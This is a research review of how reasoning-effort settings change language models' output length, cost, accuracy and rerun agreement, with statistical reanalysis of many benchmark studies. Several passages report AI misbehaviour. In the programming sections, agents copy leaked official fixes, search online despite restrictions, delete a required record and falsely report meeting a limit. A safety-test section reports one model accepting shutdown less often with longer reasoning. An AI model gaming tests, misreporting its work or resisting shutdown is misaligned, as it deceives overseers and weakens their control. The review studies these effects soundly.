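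A differently worded instruction had a larger effect. When Carlon and colleagues asked the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, median reasoning on MMLU-Pro fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens. When they stopped every run at 512 tokens and took whatever answer was available, accuracy was 63.5% with the instruction and 59.7% without it. With a cutoff of 2,048 tokens, the difference was about 1 point and could have been due to chance.

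The effort levels of gpt-oss changed length far more than the numbers in Qwen's prompt did, although the models and methods differ too much to compare prompts and trained settings directly. Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort run finish, cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length, and compared the answers. The finished runs were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. High effort could still reach higher accuracy when allowed to finish, so its disadvantage here came mostly from being cut off. High effort is therefore a poor choice when the length limit is tight.

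### Controlling the average and controlling one run

An effort setting can control the average length of answers well even when the length of any one answer is hard to predict. For the DeepSeek model in Yuan and colleagues' study, for example, the standard deviation across answers to the same question was about 9,190 tokens. If 1,000 requests had that standard deviation and varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be about 290 tokens (9,190 divided by the square root of 1,000). A company with many requests could therefore forecast its monthly bill quite closely, even though a customer waiting for one answer could not tell whether it would take one minute or five.

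Reasoning length also varies between questions. On GPQA Diamond, 18.7% of ordinary Qwen3-14B runs were still reasoning after 8,192 tokens, far beyond the typical length. A system with a deadline has to allow for those runs. Forcing them to stop limits their cost, but the model then has to answer before it has finished reasoning, which makes the quality of its answers less predictable.

With some models, the effort setting does not even determine whether the model reasons. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels in July 2026. They left its thinking option at the default, under which the model reasons only when it judges this useful. At each level, they gave it 18 workplace and personal dilemmas, 40 times each. Each dilemma had two options and no correct answer, such as a choice between fairness and loyalty. They swapped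 the order of the options in half the runs to reveal any tendency to pick the first.

| Effort level | Runs with visible reasoning | Average share of runs with the more frequent choice |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0% | 97% |
| medium | 0% | 98% |
| high | 3.3% | 98% |
| xhigh | 11.2% | 96% |
| max | 21.8% | 97% |

The last column is calculated from Won and colleagues' index of how one-sided the choices on each dilemma were. Effort clearly changed how often the model reasoned, but the choices showed no detectable change. They were already so consistent at low effort that they had little room to improve, so this is a weak test of whether more effort makes answers more consistent. It is better evidence about the setting itself, because even at the highest level available, nearly four in five runs contained no visible reasoning.

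How often a model reasoned at the same effort level also varied with the test conditions and the question. In another batch at maximum effort, with prompts in Korean instead of English and the thinking option explicitly switched on, Claude Opus 5 reasoned in 68.3% of runs. Won and colleagues made both changes at once, so the cause is unclear. The older Claude Opus 4.8, also at maximum effort, reasoned in 32 of 40 runs on one dilemma and in none on nine others. At a rate of 32 in 40, about 32% of pairs of runs on the same request would differ in whether the model reasoned at all.

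### Changes in conduct

On those dilemmas, effort changed how much the models reasoned but not what they chose. In longer interactions, it can change what a model does. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) placed models in small teams with a scripted teammate who causes a problem, such as by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a key fact. The test has 240 tasks in eight dimensions of teamwork, and each model is scored only on the tasks it can solve alone. Six of the models ran at both high effort and the lightest reasoning setting their interface offered, which the study calls the default.

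High effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Four of the eight dimensions improved significantly. Taking initiative improved the most, by 8.4 points on average. It means acting on a need that nobody has assigned, such as getting a colleague's order out before a price rise. Emotional intelligence, measured by whether the model brings an upset colleague back into the work, rose by 6.9.

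All six models handled conflict worse at high effort than at the default, by 0.3 to 11.7 points. In these tasks, the model divides resources with a teammate who demands a particular split and threatens to walk away. The model is told to seek the highest combined score for both sides. Wu and colleagues paired the runs by task and random seed, and found that the model gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs and only at the default in 37. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to the teammate in 90% of runs at the default and 96% at high effort.

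How serious this is depends on the scoring, which gives half credit for holding firm without reaching the best deal and none for conceding. Across models at the default setting, agreements reached by conceding still kept 93% of the best possible joint value. Even if a user would accept such deals, the shift matters because someone who raised the effort level hoping for more careful negotiation would get an agent that concedes more often, which the setting's name doesn't suggest.

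The token count can be a poor guide to the work a model does. At high effort, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote 26% more output tokens per run on the initiative tasks than at its default setting, but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It read less of the team's shared workspace, which contained the unassigned problem, and its success rate on these tasks fell from 52% to 27%. The cost of its whole evaluation hardly changed, so a user could not have noticed the difference from the bill alone.

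## Do reruns agree more at a higher effort setting?

Higher effort tends to make reruns agree more on tasks a model already solved more than half the time, and less on tasks it had almost never solved. Changes in accuracy explain most of the difference. Few researchers have measured this directly, and much of the evidence comes from experiments that repeated each task for other reasons.

### An experiment that found no change

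*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. It repeated each configuration up to 30 times with the same model, prompt and tasks, and recorded the score and cost of every run. The six sets of tasks cover number puzzles (make 24 from four given numbers), programming, questions that draw on several documents, college science, the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, and Shakespearean sonnets that must contain certain words. One part of the study compared 12 models with a plain prompt. Another compared ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. These included step-by-step prompting, several kinds of search, and majority voting, which had the noisiest scores of the ten by the paper's measure.

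On the questions that draw on several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of comparisons between single runs, so someone who ran each strategy once could easily have picked the wrong one.

Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variation in item scores into its sources. Across the 12 models, 26.7% of the variation remained after they accounted for the benchmark, the model, the item, how well that model does on that item, shifts that affect a whole run, and token use. This remainder is mostly the same model getting the same item right in one run and wrong in the next. The models averaged about 50%, and right-or-wrong scores with that average have a variance of 0.25, so the remainder is about 0.067. Two reruns would disagree on twice that share of items, or roughly 13%. Shifts that affect a whole run explained only 0.6% of the variation, because good and bad luck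 on separate items largely cancel out.

To find out what drives the variation between runs, Potatmitis and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They first tried temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 with three strategies on three of the benchmarks. Scores generally varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Pinhanez and colleagues got steadier multiple-choice answers at low temperatures, but the two results are compatible because the strategies Potatmitis and colleagues tested call the model many times, and some include random choices of their own.

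Potatmitis and colleagues next improved the prompts and the parsers, the programs that extract an answer from the model's text. Average scores rose for all ten strategies, from 0.11 to 0.31 for the plain prompt. They report that the spread between runs stayed the same, but their published confidence intervals widened for eight of the ten strategies. Unless they ran the improved prompts fewer times, wider intervals are expected when success rates rise from near zero towards the middle of the range.

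Search strategies normally have the language model score its own partial solutions. When Potatmitis and colleagues replaced that scoring with an always-correct checker on the number puzzles, all three strategies they tested scored higher and varied less. In three pairs of models, each from the same family, the larger model was also more accurate and varied less.

Potamitis and colleagues ran GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash ten times at each effort setting on all six sets of tasks. Output tokens rose steadily with effort, but the differences in score between settings were no larger than the variation between runs. They concluded that the extra tokens neither raised quality nor reduced variance.

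### What ten runs can detect

The conclusion about variance is stronger than ten runs can support. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that nine runs would be enough to show that a standard deviation of 4 points exceeds a threshold of 2.1. But showing that scores vary less at high effort than at low effort is harder, because both standard deviations are uncertain.

With ten runs at each setting, a standard test for comparing two variances (the F-test) detects a difference at the usual 5% level only if one variance is at least about four times the other. If higher effort halved the variance of the score, which would mean that two reruns disagreed on half as many items, ten runs per setting on one benchmark would detect the change only about 16% of the time. Pooling all six benchmarks would detect a halving about 70% of the time, but would detect a fall of a quarter less than 20% of the time.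 The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence against a large improvement in these three models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

Potatmitis and colleagues also classified each item as better, worse or unchanged at higher effort, using confidence intervals from the ten runs. These intervals are so wide that an item could go from usually failing to usually succeeding and still count as unchanged. For example, under the Wilson method, which is a common choice, the 95% intervals for three and nine successes in ten runs overlap slightly.

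The experiment is also limited because accuracy stayed flat across effort settings, which left little opportunity for agreement to rise. Other experiments have found large gains in accuracy from effort. Formatting may partly explain the flat scores. Better prompts and parsers nearly tripled the plain prompt's score on GPT-4.1 Nano, so the original setup had been marking many usable answers as wrong. If the effort experiment lost answers in the same way, longer reasoning could not have recovered them.

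### Repeated attempts at competition mathematics

Sun and colleagues tested their eight models on four benchmarks. At each effort level, every model made ten attempts at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and four attempts at each of 198 graduate-level science questions. It made only one attempt at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. Sun and colleagues do not report how often reruns agree, but their AIME results allow an estimate.

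They calculated the confidence interval for each accuracy by resampling whole problems, keeping all ten attempts at each problem together, so the width of the interval reflects how much the success rate varies between problems. A right-or-wrong score has a total variance of a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. Any variance not explained by differences between problems must come from variation between attempts at the same problem.

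At low effort, for example, Kimi K3's accuracy was 65.7%, with an interval from 54% to 76%. That implies a standard error of about 5.6 points and a variance between problems of 30 × 0.056², or about 0.094. The total variance is 0.225, which leaves 0.131 for variation between attempts. Multiplying by 10/9 to correct for having only ten attempts gives 0.145. The expected share of problems on which two reruns disagree is twice this variance, or 29%.

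For each model, the table compares the lowest setting that has reasoning switched on to the highest setting tested. The last column shows the maximum disagreement possible at the given accuracy, which would occur if every problem had the same success rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated disagreement of two reruns | Most disagreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 66% → 91% | 29% → 14% | 45% → 17% |
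| GPT-5.6-luna | 76% → 97% | 24% → 6% | 37% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% → 97% | 22% → 3% | 40% → 5% |
| Inkling | 78% → 94% | 21% → 3% | 35% → 11% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90% → 97% | 11% → 5% | 18% → 6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% → 91% | 11% → 6% | 24% → 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% → 95% | 4% → 8% | 7% → 9% |

Rounding in the published intervals makes most of these estimates uncertain by a point or two, and the method is cruder when accuracy is close to 100%. The eighth model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored 97% even at low effort, so it had little room to change.

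Six of the seven models became much more repeatable at higher effort, which benefits a user with problems like these. But there is no consistent sign that repeatability improved beyond what came with the gain in accuracy. Kimi K3's reruns disagreed about half as often at the top setting, but their disagreement moved closer to the maximum possible at their accuracy, because the remaining errors were spread more evenly over the problems. Inkling's disagreement moved further from that maximum, because its remaining errors fell mostly on a few problems that it kept getting wrong.

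DeepSeek V4 Flash was no more accurate at max effort than at low, giving 11 wrong answers in 300 attempts at low and 14 at max. The intervals suggest that most of the 11 were repeated failures on a single problem, whereas the 14 were spread over several. Its reruns therefore disagreed more often at max, although these numbers are small.

Going from no reasoning to low effort tripled GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy, from 25% to 76%, but also raised the estimated disagreement between reruns from 17% to 24%. Disagreement then fell to 12% at medium effort, 7% at high and 6% at the top setting. With some reasoning, the model occasionally got right many questions it had consistently got wrong, and with more reasoning it got most of those right reliably.

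### Reruns of long programming tasks

On harder work, many tasks may still be partway through that process when a model reaches its highest effort setting. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long software-engineering tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the tasks are written from scratch, hand-written programs check how the resulting code behaves, and each model attempts the whole set four times at each effort setting.

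Sun and colleagues used these published runs to calculate the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. For GPT-5.6-luna, the chance was 2.8% with both attempts at low effort, 70.6% with both at xhigh (the highest level in this comparison), and 57.1% with one at each.

Those three figures imply that reruns agreed less often at xhigh than at low effort. Two low-effort runs disagreed at most 2.8% of the time, because runs can disagree only if one of them succeeds. Adding a low-effort attempt to an xhigh run can raise accuracy by at most 2.8 points and cannot lower it, so a single xhigh run has an accuracy between 54.3% and 57.1%. The disagreement rate is twice the gap between pass@2 and pass@1, so two xhigh runs disagreed between 27% and 33% of the time.

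Raising the effort made this model's reruns disagree at least about ten times as often. The higher setting was still clearly better, because the chance of two successes in a row rose from almost nothing to about 40%. But a user who had seen the model complete one of these tasks at xhigh could expect a second run to succeed only about three times in four.

GPT-5.6-luna is an extreme case because it could do almost none of these tasks at low effort. The other four models succeeded much more often at their lowest effort level, and for them the same three figures are consistent with a wide range of disagreement rates.

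### Tasks lost at higher effort

Sun and colleagues describe a different kind of disagreement, in which a model solves a task at one effort level and fails it at a higher one. An average score can obscure these lost tasks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five tasks and losing eight. All eight models lost at least one task on this benchmark between their lowest and highest effort levels.

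With one attempt per level, chance alone produces some reversals, so those lost tasks don't show that the extra effort did harm. If the success rate p on a task is the same at both levels, the chance of solving it at the lower level and failing it at the higher one is p(1 − p). The expected number of lost tasks is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the tasks, and the expected number gained is the same. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each of 26 of the 89 tasks, and always solved or always failed the rest, it would lose about 6.5 tasks and gain about 6.5 even if effort had no effect.

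GPT-5.6-sol's 13 changed tasks split eight to five. If effort made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time. Kimi K3's drop from 69 tasks solved at low effort to 65 at max is also consistent with chance. It solved 75 at one or the other, so it lost ten tasks and gained six, and a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time.

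This test cannot show that the higher setting is harmless either. With 13 changed tasks, only a split of at least 11 to 2 would be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderately harmful effect.

On the science questions, Sun and colleagues count a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Between low and medium effort, Inkling gained 21 questions and lost five. A split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance (about 0.25%), so medium effort was better overall. Luck could still explain the five losses, although they look more serious than losses from single runs because all four attempts at medium effort failed. A model with a 16% chance of success on each attempt solves a question at least once in four attempts about half the time. If its success rate stayed the same, about one such question in four would be solved at low effort and lost at medium,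 which is also the maximum for single runs. Requiring four failures therefore makes chance losses rare on questions that the model usually solves, but not on those it rarely solves.

The same applies to the repeated runs on DeepSWE, where Sun and colleagues again counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and xhigh, cutting its total from 90 to 85. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 36% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol lost three and gained two at the same step. GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost eight between high and max, but even that improvement was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

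Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reversals persist in the repeated runs at rates comparable to chance, so they call them observed reversals, not systematic declines. The lost tasks are good evidence that outcomes vary from run to run, but not that thinking longer makes an agent worse at particular tasks. Showing that would take many more runs of the same tasks at both effort levels. Either way, someone who has seen an agent complete a task once has no guarantee that it will do so again at higher effort.

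### Reasoning models compared with other models

Rabanser and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that do not. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Across reruns, an agent tended to choose similar kinds of steps but carried them out in a different order. Token use and computing time also varied widely, especially on GAIA, where agents search the open web.

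Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their lead was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent on the airline tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can differ more. Low accuracy may explain it equally well, because a weak model repeatedly fails the same tasks.

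GPT-5.5 is newer than Claude 3 Haiku and almost four times as accurate on τ-bench's airline tasks, but its reruns agree only slightly more often. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome-consistency score of 0.829 for GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), and 20.5% and 0.761 for Claude 3 Haiku (*Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Both accuracies are equally far from 50%, so the lowest possible consistency score is the same for both models. The figures fit three runs per task, in which GPT-5.5 had the same outcome every time on 21 of the 26 tasks and Claude 3 Haiku on 19.

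Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of effort, because reasoning models also tend to be newer and differ in their training. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard allows a better comparison because it has results for GPT-5.2 at two settings. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and a consistency score of 0.795 for the version that Rabanser and colleagues do not class as a reasoning model. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a higher accuracy of 67.7% but a lower consistency score of 0.538.

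The xhigh score of 0.538, which suggests that a large increase in effort sharply reduced the model's consistency, predates the correction of the formula. It matches 14 unanimous tasks out of 26, with every task with mixed results scoring zero. The accuracy is consistent with five runs per task, and the corrected formula would give a score between 0.56 and 0.70.

The share of pairs of runs that disagree is a fairer comparison, because it does not depend on the number of runs. The figures for plain GPT-5.2 are consistent with three runs and six mixed tasks. With three runs, two of the three pairs disagree on each mixed task, so the overall rate is about 15%. At xhigh, there were five runs and 12 mixed tasks. Between 40% and 60% of pairs disagree on each mixed task, depending on how the runs split, so the overall rate is 18% to 28%. With only 26 tasks, the difference could be luck. These results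 do not support the idea that the higher setting made GPT-5.2 more repeatable, even though it was more accurate.

Resource use may have become slightly less predictable too. The site's score for resource consistency was 0.811 for plain GPT-5.2 and 0.768 at xhigh. If the score's formula was the same on both pages, the typical variation in time and cost between reruns rose from about 21% to 26% of the average.

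### The cost of tasks that low effort already solves

Sun and colleagues compared the average cost of each effort level on the tasks that a model had solved at every level, where higher effort couldn't improve the outcome. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

Most increases were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Reasoning tokens accounted for only part of that increase. The agent averaged 28.4 calls to the model at xhigh, up from 14.7 at low, and each call sends the growing record of earlier steps back to the model. The cost of this input alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task.

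In the repeated runs on DeepSWE, the average cost of tasks solved at every effort level also rose with each step up in effort for all five models. From low to xhigh, it rose about fourfold for GPT-5.6-sol and fivefold for Claude Sonnet 5. The extra cost is therefore clearly systematic, unlike the lost tasks.

Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, the model cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, because it made an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

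Waiting time adds to the difference. Sun and colleagues estimated how long a user would wait for each model's output and valued that time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. Including it raised the cost of a software repair by GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it is probably too high for people who leave an agent to work in the background.

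When Potatmitis and colleagues ran GPT-5 Nano 30 times on the number puzzles at the same settings, the more expensive runs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.76. One likely reason is that the model writes more when it is stuck. A run that goes over budget may therefore also have worse answers.

### More checking and more copying

Agents use some of the extra compute to check their work. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of agent runs, then counted the steps where the agent planned a check, ran one, or compared a result with what it expected. The average number of these steps rose on Terminal-Bench tasks where Claude Sonnet 5 got the same result at its lowest and highest settings. It rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks the model passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

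Checking helps only if the agent checks the right thing. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a code repository. At maximum effort it checked more than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record the test required. The lower-effort run passed. In another task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the test showed that it did not. These are single runs, so they show that an agent can check its work and still fail, but not how often this happens.

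Higher effort also made agents more likely to look for an existing answer. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro sometimes leaves the official repair in the repository's history, where an agent can find it. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. In one example, the agent wrote its own repair, then found the official one and overwrote its work with it. It ran the tests and confirmed that the files matched exactly. The run without reasoning solved the same task from the description and the code for about a fifth of the price.

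Sun and colleagues then made a corrected version, removing the history and restricting internet access. At xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks, but the restrictions blocked every attempt. Its success rate had risen from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh in the original version, but was 59.1% at both settings in the corrected one. At their highest settings, all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower in the corrected version than in the original.

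The corrected result covers only 44 tasks, so it does not prove that effort is useless for software repair, and Kimi K3 still improved from 54.5% to 70.5%. But a leak like this can distort agreement as well as accuracy. An agent that finds and copies the official repair will probably succeed on every rerun, so its results at high effort would look more repeatable than they would be on a new problem with no repair to copy.

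## When does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy on easy questions that contain misleading details, because it gives the model more chances to abandon a correct answer. The clearest evidence comes from questions that researchers wrote to provoke this failure in models from 2025. On more ordinary tasks, many of the reported drops in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and a limit on output length probably caused one of the largest.

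### Easy questions that go wrong

Researchers use the term "inverse scaling" when accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for it on five main tasks in nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Two of the tasks, with 2,500 questions each, ask the model to count two items, so the answer is always 2. One task adds irrelevant mathematical statements to the question, and the other adds irrelevant Python code. In one example, the user has a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance that they are imported, and a friend thinks the number of games is probably even and no more than 38. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 more than once,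 then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

A third task has 812 simple questions worded like famous paradoxes. One describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1).

In the fourth task, the model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. The task covers 500 students, and the prompt for each includes zero, eight or 16 worked examples. One student's real grade was 7.3. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In the longer reasoning, the model focused on the student's nine hours of daily physical activity.

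The last task has 200 logic puzzles. In the largest, eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, favourite flower, sport and so on. The model must work out from dozens of clues, for example, where the supporter of a certain football team stands.

### How often accuracy fell

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the controlled set-up, they told the model to use all of a given reasoning budget, with keywords that ranged from "think" to "ultrathink". OpenAI's models were set to low, medium or high effort instead. Each model answered every question three times per budget. In the natural set-up, they mentioned no budget, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. They then compared accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest.

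They called a trend inverse only if accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. For the grades, the typical prediction error (the root mean square error) had to rise by more than 0.05. Larger changes with overlapping intervals counted as noisy, and smaller changes as flat. By these rules, the number of models with an inverse trend was:

| Task | Controlled set-up | Natural set-up |
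|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematical distractors | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Counting, with Python distractors | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Grades, without examples | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

In the controlled set-up, only the three Claude models got worse at counting. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors, and to about 80% with Python code. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to 100% with the mathematical distractors and improved with the Python ones. The largest fall was in the natural set-up, where DeepSeek R1 answered counting questions with five mathematical distractors. Its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%.

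Longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on standard tests. Gema and colleagues gave three of the models four sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which includes irrelevant facts, and accuracy hardly changed with the reasoning budget. The models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, so the results don't cover very long reasoning. Accuracy also mostly stayed flat or rose on nine tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones in earlier research.

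The type of distractor also mattered. When Gema and colleagues replaced the mathematics and code with remarks about philosophy, cognitive bias or AI alignment, accuracy fell by at most 2 points. They acknowledge that most of their tasks are synthetic, so the results show that inverse scaling can happen but are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter it.

### Is length the cause or a symptom?

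The controlled set-up provides better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because the experimenters chose the reasoning budget. In the natural set-up, a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but an attempt can still start badly and become long as the model tries to recover.

The logic puzzle results suggest that models sometimes reason for longer because they are already stuck. All nine models were less accurate in their longest answers than in their shortest. When told to reason for longer, however, none showed a downward trend in accuracy, and the three Claude models and o3-mini improved. Gema and colleagues read this as a sign that models allocate their own reasoning poorly. A simpler explanation is that the models reasoned for longer when they had hit a contradiction. This fits what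 Gema and colleagues found in the transcripts. The shortest answers worked through the clues in order, while the longest tried one hypothesis after another, particularly when the model was trying to resolve a contradiction.

The controlled set-up also has a weakness, because telling a model to use thousands of tokens may imply that the question is hard and the obvious answer is wrong. Gema and colleagues therefore tried a third version, which stated a budget but added that the model need not use all of it. The Claude models still got worse with mathematical distractors, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell less with Python distractors. The forceful wording therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

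### How more reasoning leads to a wrong answer

In the transcripts of the counting tasks, the models tend to try to use every number in the question. They often reach the simple answer partway through, then return to the distractors. Gema and colleagues suggest that training has led models to attempt complicated solutions when a question looks like a mathematical puzzle. A result from the paradox task supports this. OpenAI's o3 did better with more distractors in the question, apparently because they made the famous paradox harder to recognise.

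When predicting students' grades without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor, which has a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. With larger reasoning budgets, its predictions followed study hours less closely and gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict little. In the controlled set-up, worked examples stopped the decline in accuracy in three of the four models that had shown it (all but o3-mini), because the models could compare the student with similar ones whose grades were given.

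Models can also reject correct answers while checking them. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models lengthened their reasoning mostly by revising what they had already written, and wrote "Wait" more often as the reasoning grew longer. In some cases the model reached the right answer, then abandoned it and followed a longer, incorrect path. Accuracy at first rose with length, then fell as the output became repetitive.

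Repeated checking can raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones. Suppose each check overturns a right answer 2% of the time and corrects a wrong one 10% of the time. If the model's first answers are right 99% of the time, ten checks lower its accuracy to about 88%. If they are right 30% of the time, ten checks raise it to about 68%. In both cases, further checks move accuracy towards 83% (0.10 divided by 0.12), where as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. These rates are invented, and real ones differ from question to question, but inverse scaling requires only a high starting accuracy and checks that are sometimes wrong.

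### Whether the same questions fail every time

Longer reasoning could in principle make a model's answers less accurate and more repeatable, but only if the extra reasoning leads to the same mistake on most runs.

The results of the natural set-up suggest the opposite. Only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong can create a gap in accuracy between its shortest and longest answers, because a question it always fails lowers both equally. DeepSeek R1's 40-point fall therefore means that on at least 40% of the questions with five distractors, the model gave a right short answer and a wrong long one to the same prompt. Two of the five answers picked at random would disagree on right or wrong on at least 16% of the five-distractor questions. The same reasoning applies to the logic puzzles, on which every model had mixed results.

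Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the counting questions in the controlled set-up correctly, so its reruns nearly always agreed and repeatability had almost no room to improve. At 85% accuracy, reruns would disagree on 0% of questions if the model got the same 15% wrong every time, and on about 26% if every question had the same success rate. The published averages do not show where in that range the model was.

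The grade predictions are the best candidate for a steady error. With longer reasoning, their correlation with study hours weakened while their correlation with sleep and stress grew. Random scatter alone would have weakened all of these correlations, so the mistakes had a consistent direction, though individual predictions may still have varied a good deal.

### Statements about being switched off

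Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of questions, from a 2023 collection, about behaviour that could matter for safety. The questions ask, for example, whether a model would seek power or wealth, accept changes to its goals, or coordinate with other AI systems. The score is the share of answers that match what the test's designers considered safe, because the questions have no factually correct answer.

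Most results were flat or noisy. Gema and colleagues closely examined one exception, Survival Instinct, a set of 953 questions about being shut down or replaced. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown or replacement fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer, a drop far too large to be chance with so many questions. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1.

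Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about being shut down. With a large reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop existing, though it also questioned whether that reluctance was genuine. This change appeared in one 2025 model's written answers to a multiple-choice test, which did not examine what the model would do to avoid a shutdown. The change does show that the results of a safety test run at one effort setting may not hold for the same model at another.

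### Falls that could be luck

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons on more realistic tasks. They ran agents 21,730 times on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They compared Claude models with reasoning off and at a high setting, and o4-mini at low and high effort. The study is often taken as evidence that more effort lowers accuracy, and its abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The 21 of 36 figure comes from the caption to the results, which is more cautious because "did not improve" can include cases where accuracy stayed the same.

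"Did not improve" includes ties, so accuracy may have fallen in fewer than 21 cases. Even if it fell in all 21, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40% of the time if effort made no difference. These results are good evidence that effort often failed to help agents in 2025, but not that it harmed them.

The other comparison comes from a company that builds AI research agents. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* gives scores on more than 150 web-research tasks, such as finding a dataset or checking a fact:

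| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 → $0.46 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 → $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 → $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 → $0.39 |

FutureSearch published no error bars. If each task is scored right or wrong and two runs of a model disagree on only 10% of 150 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 2.6 points, which is more than the largest difference in the table (2 points). The rise in cost is much clearer, since high effort cost more for all four models.

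FutureSearch argues that web research depends on finding information, so extra deliberation leads the agent to doubt good findings and pursue marginal sources. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the comparison includes no analysis of the agents' transcripts.

### A large fall under a tight limit

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall in accuracy that is too large to be luck. Each question shows a model seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with a pendulum and a balloon. The model must work out which hidden controls someone operated at each of six steps, and an answer counts as correct only if all six steps are right. Two models answered the same 200 questions at three effort settings.

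| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Average output tokens | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
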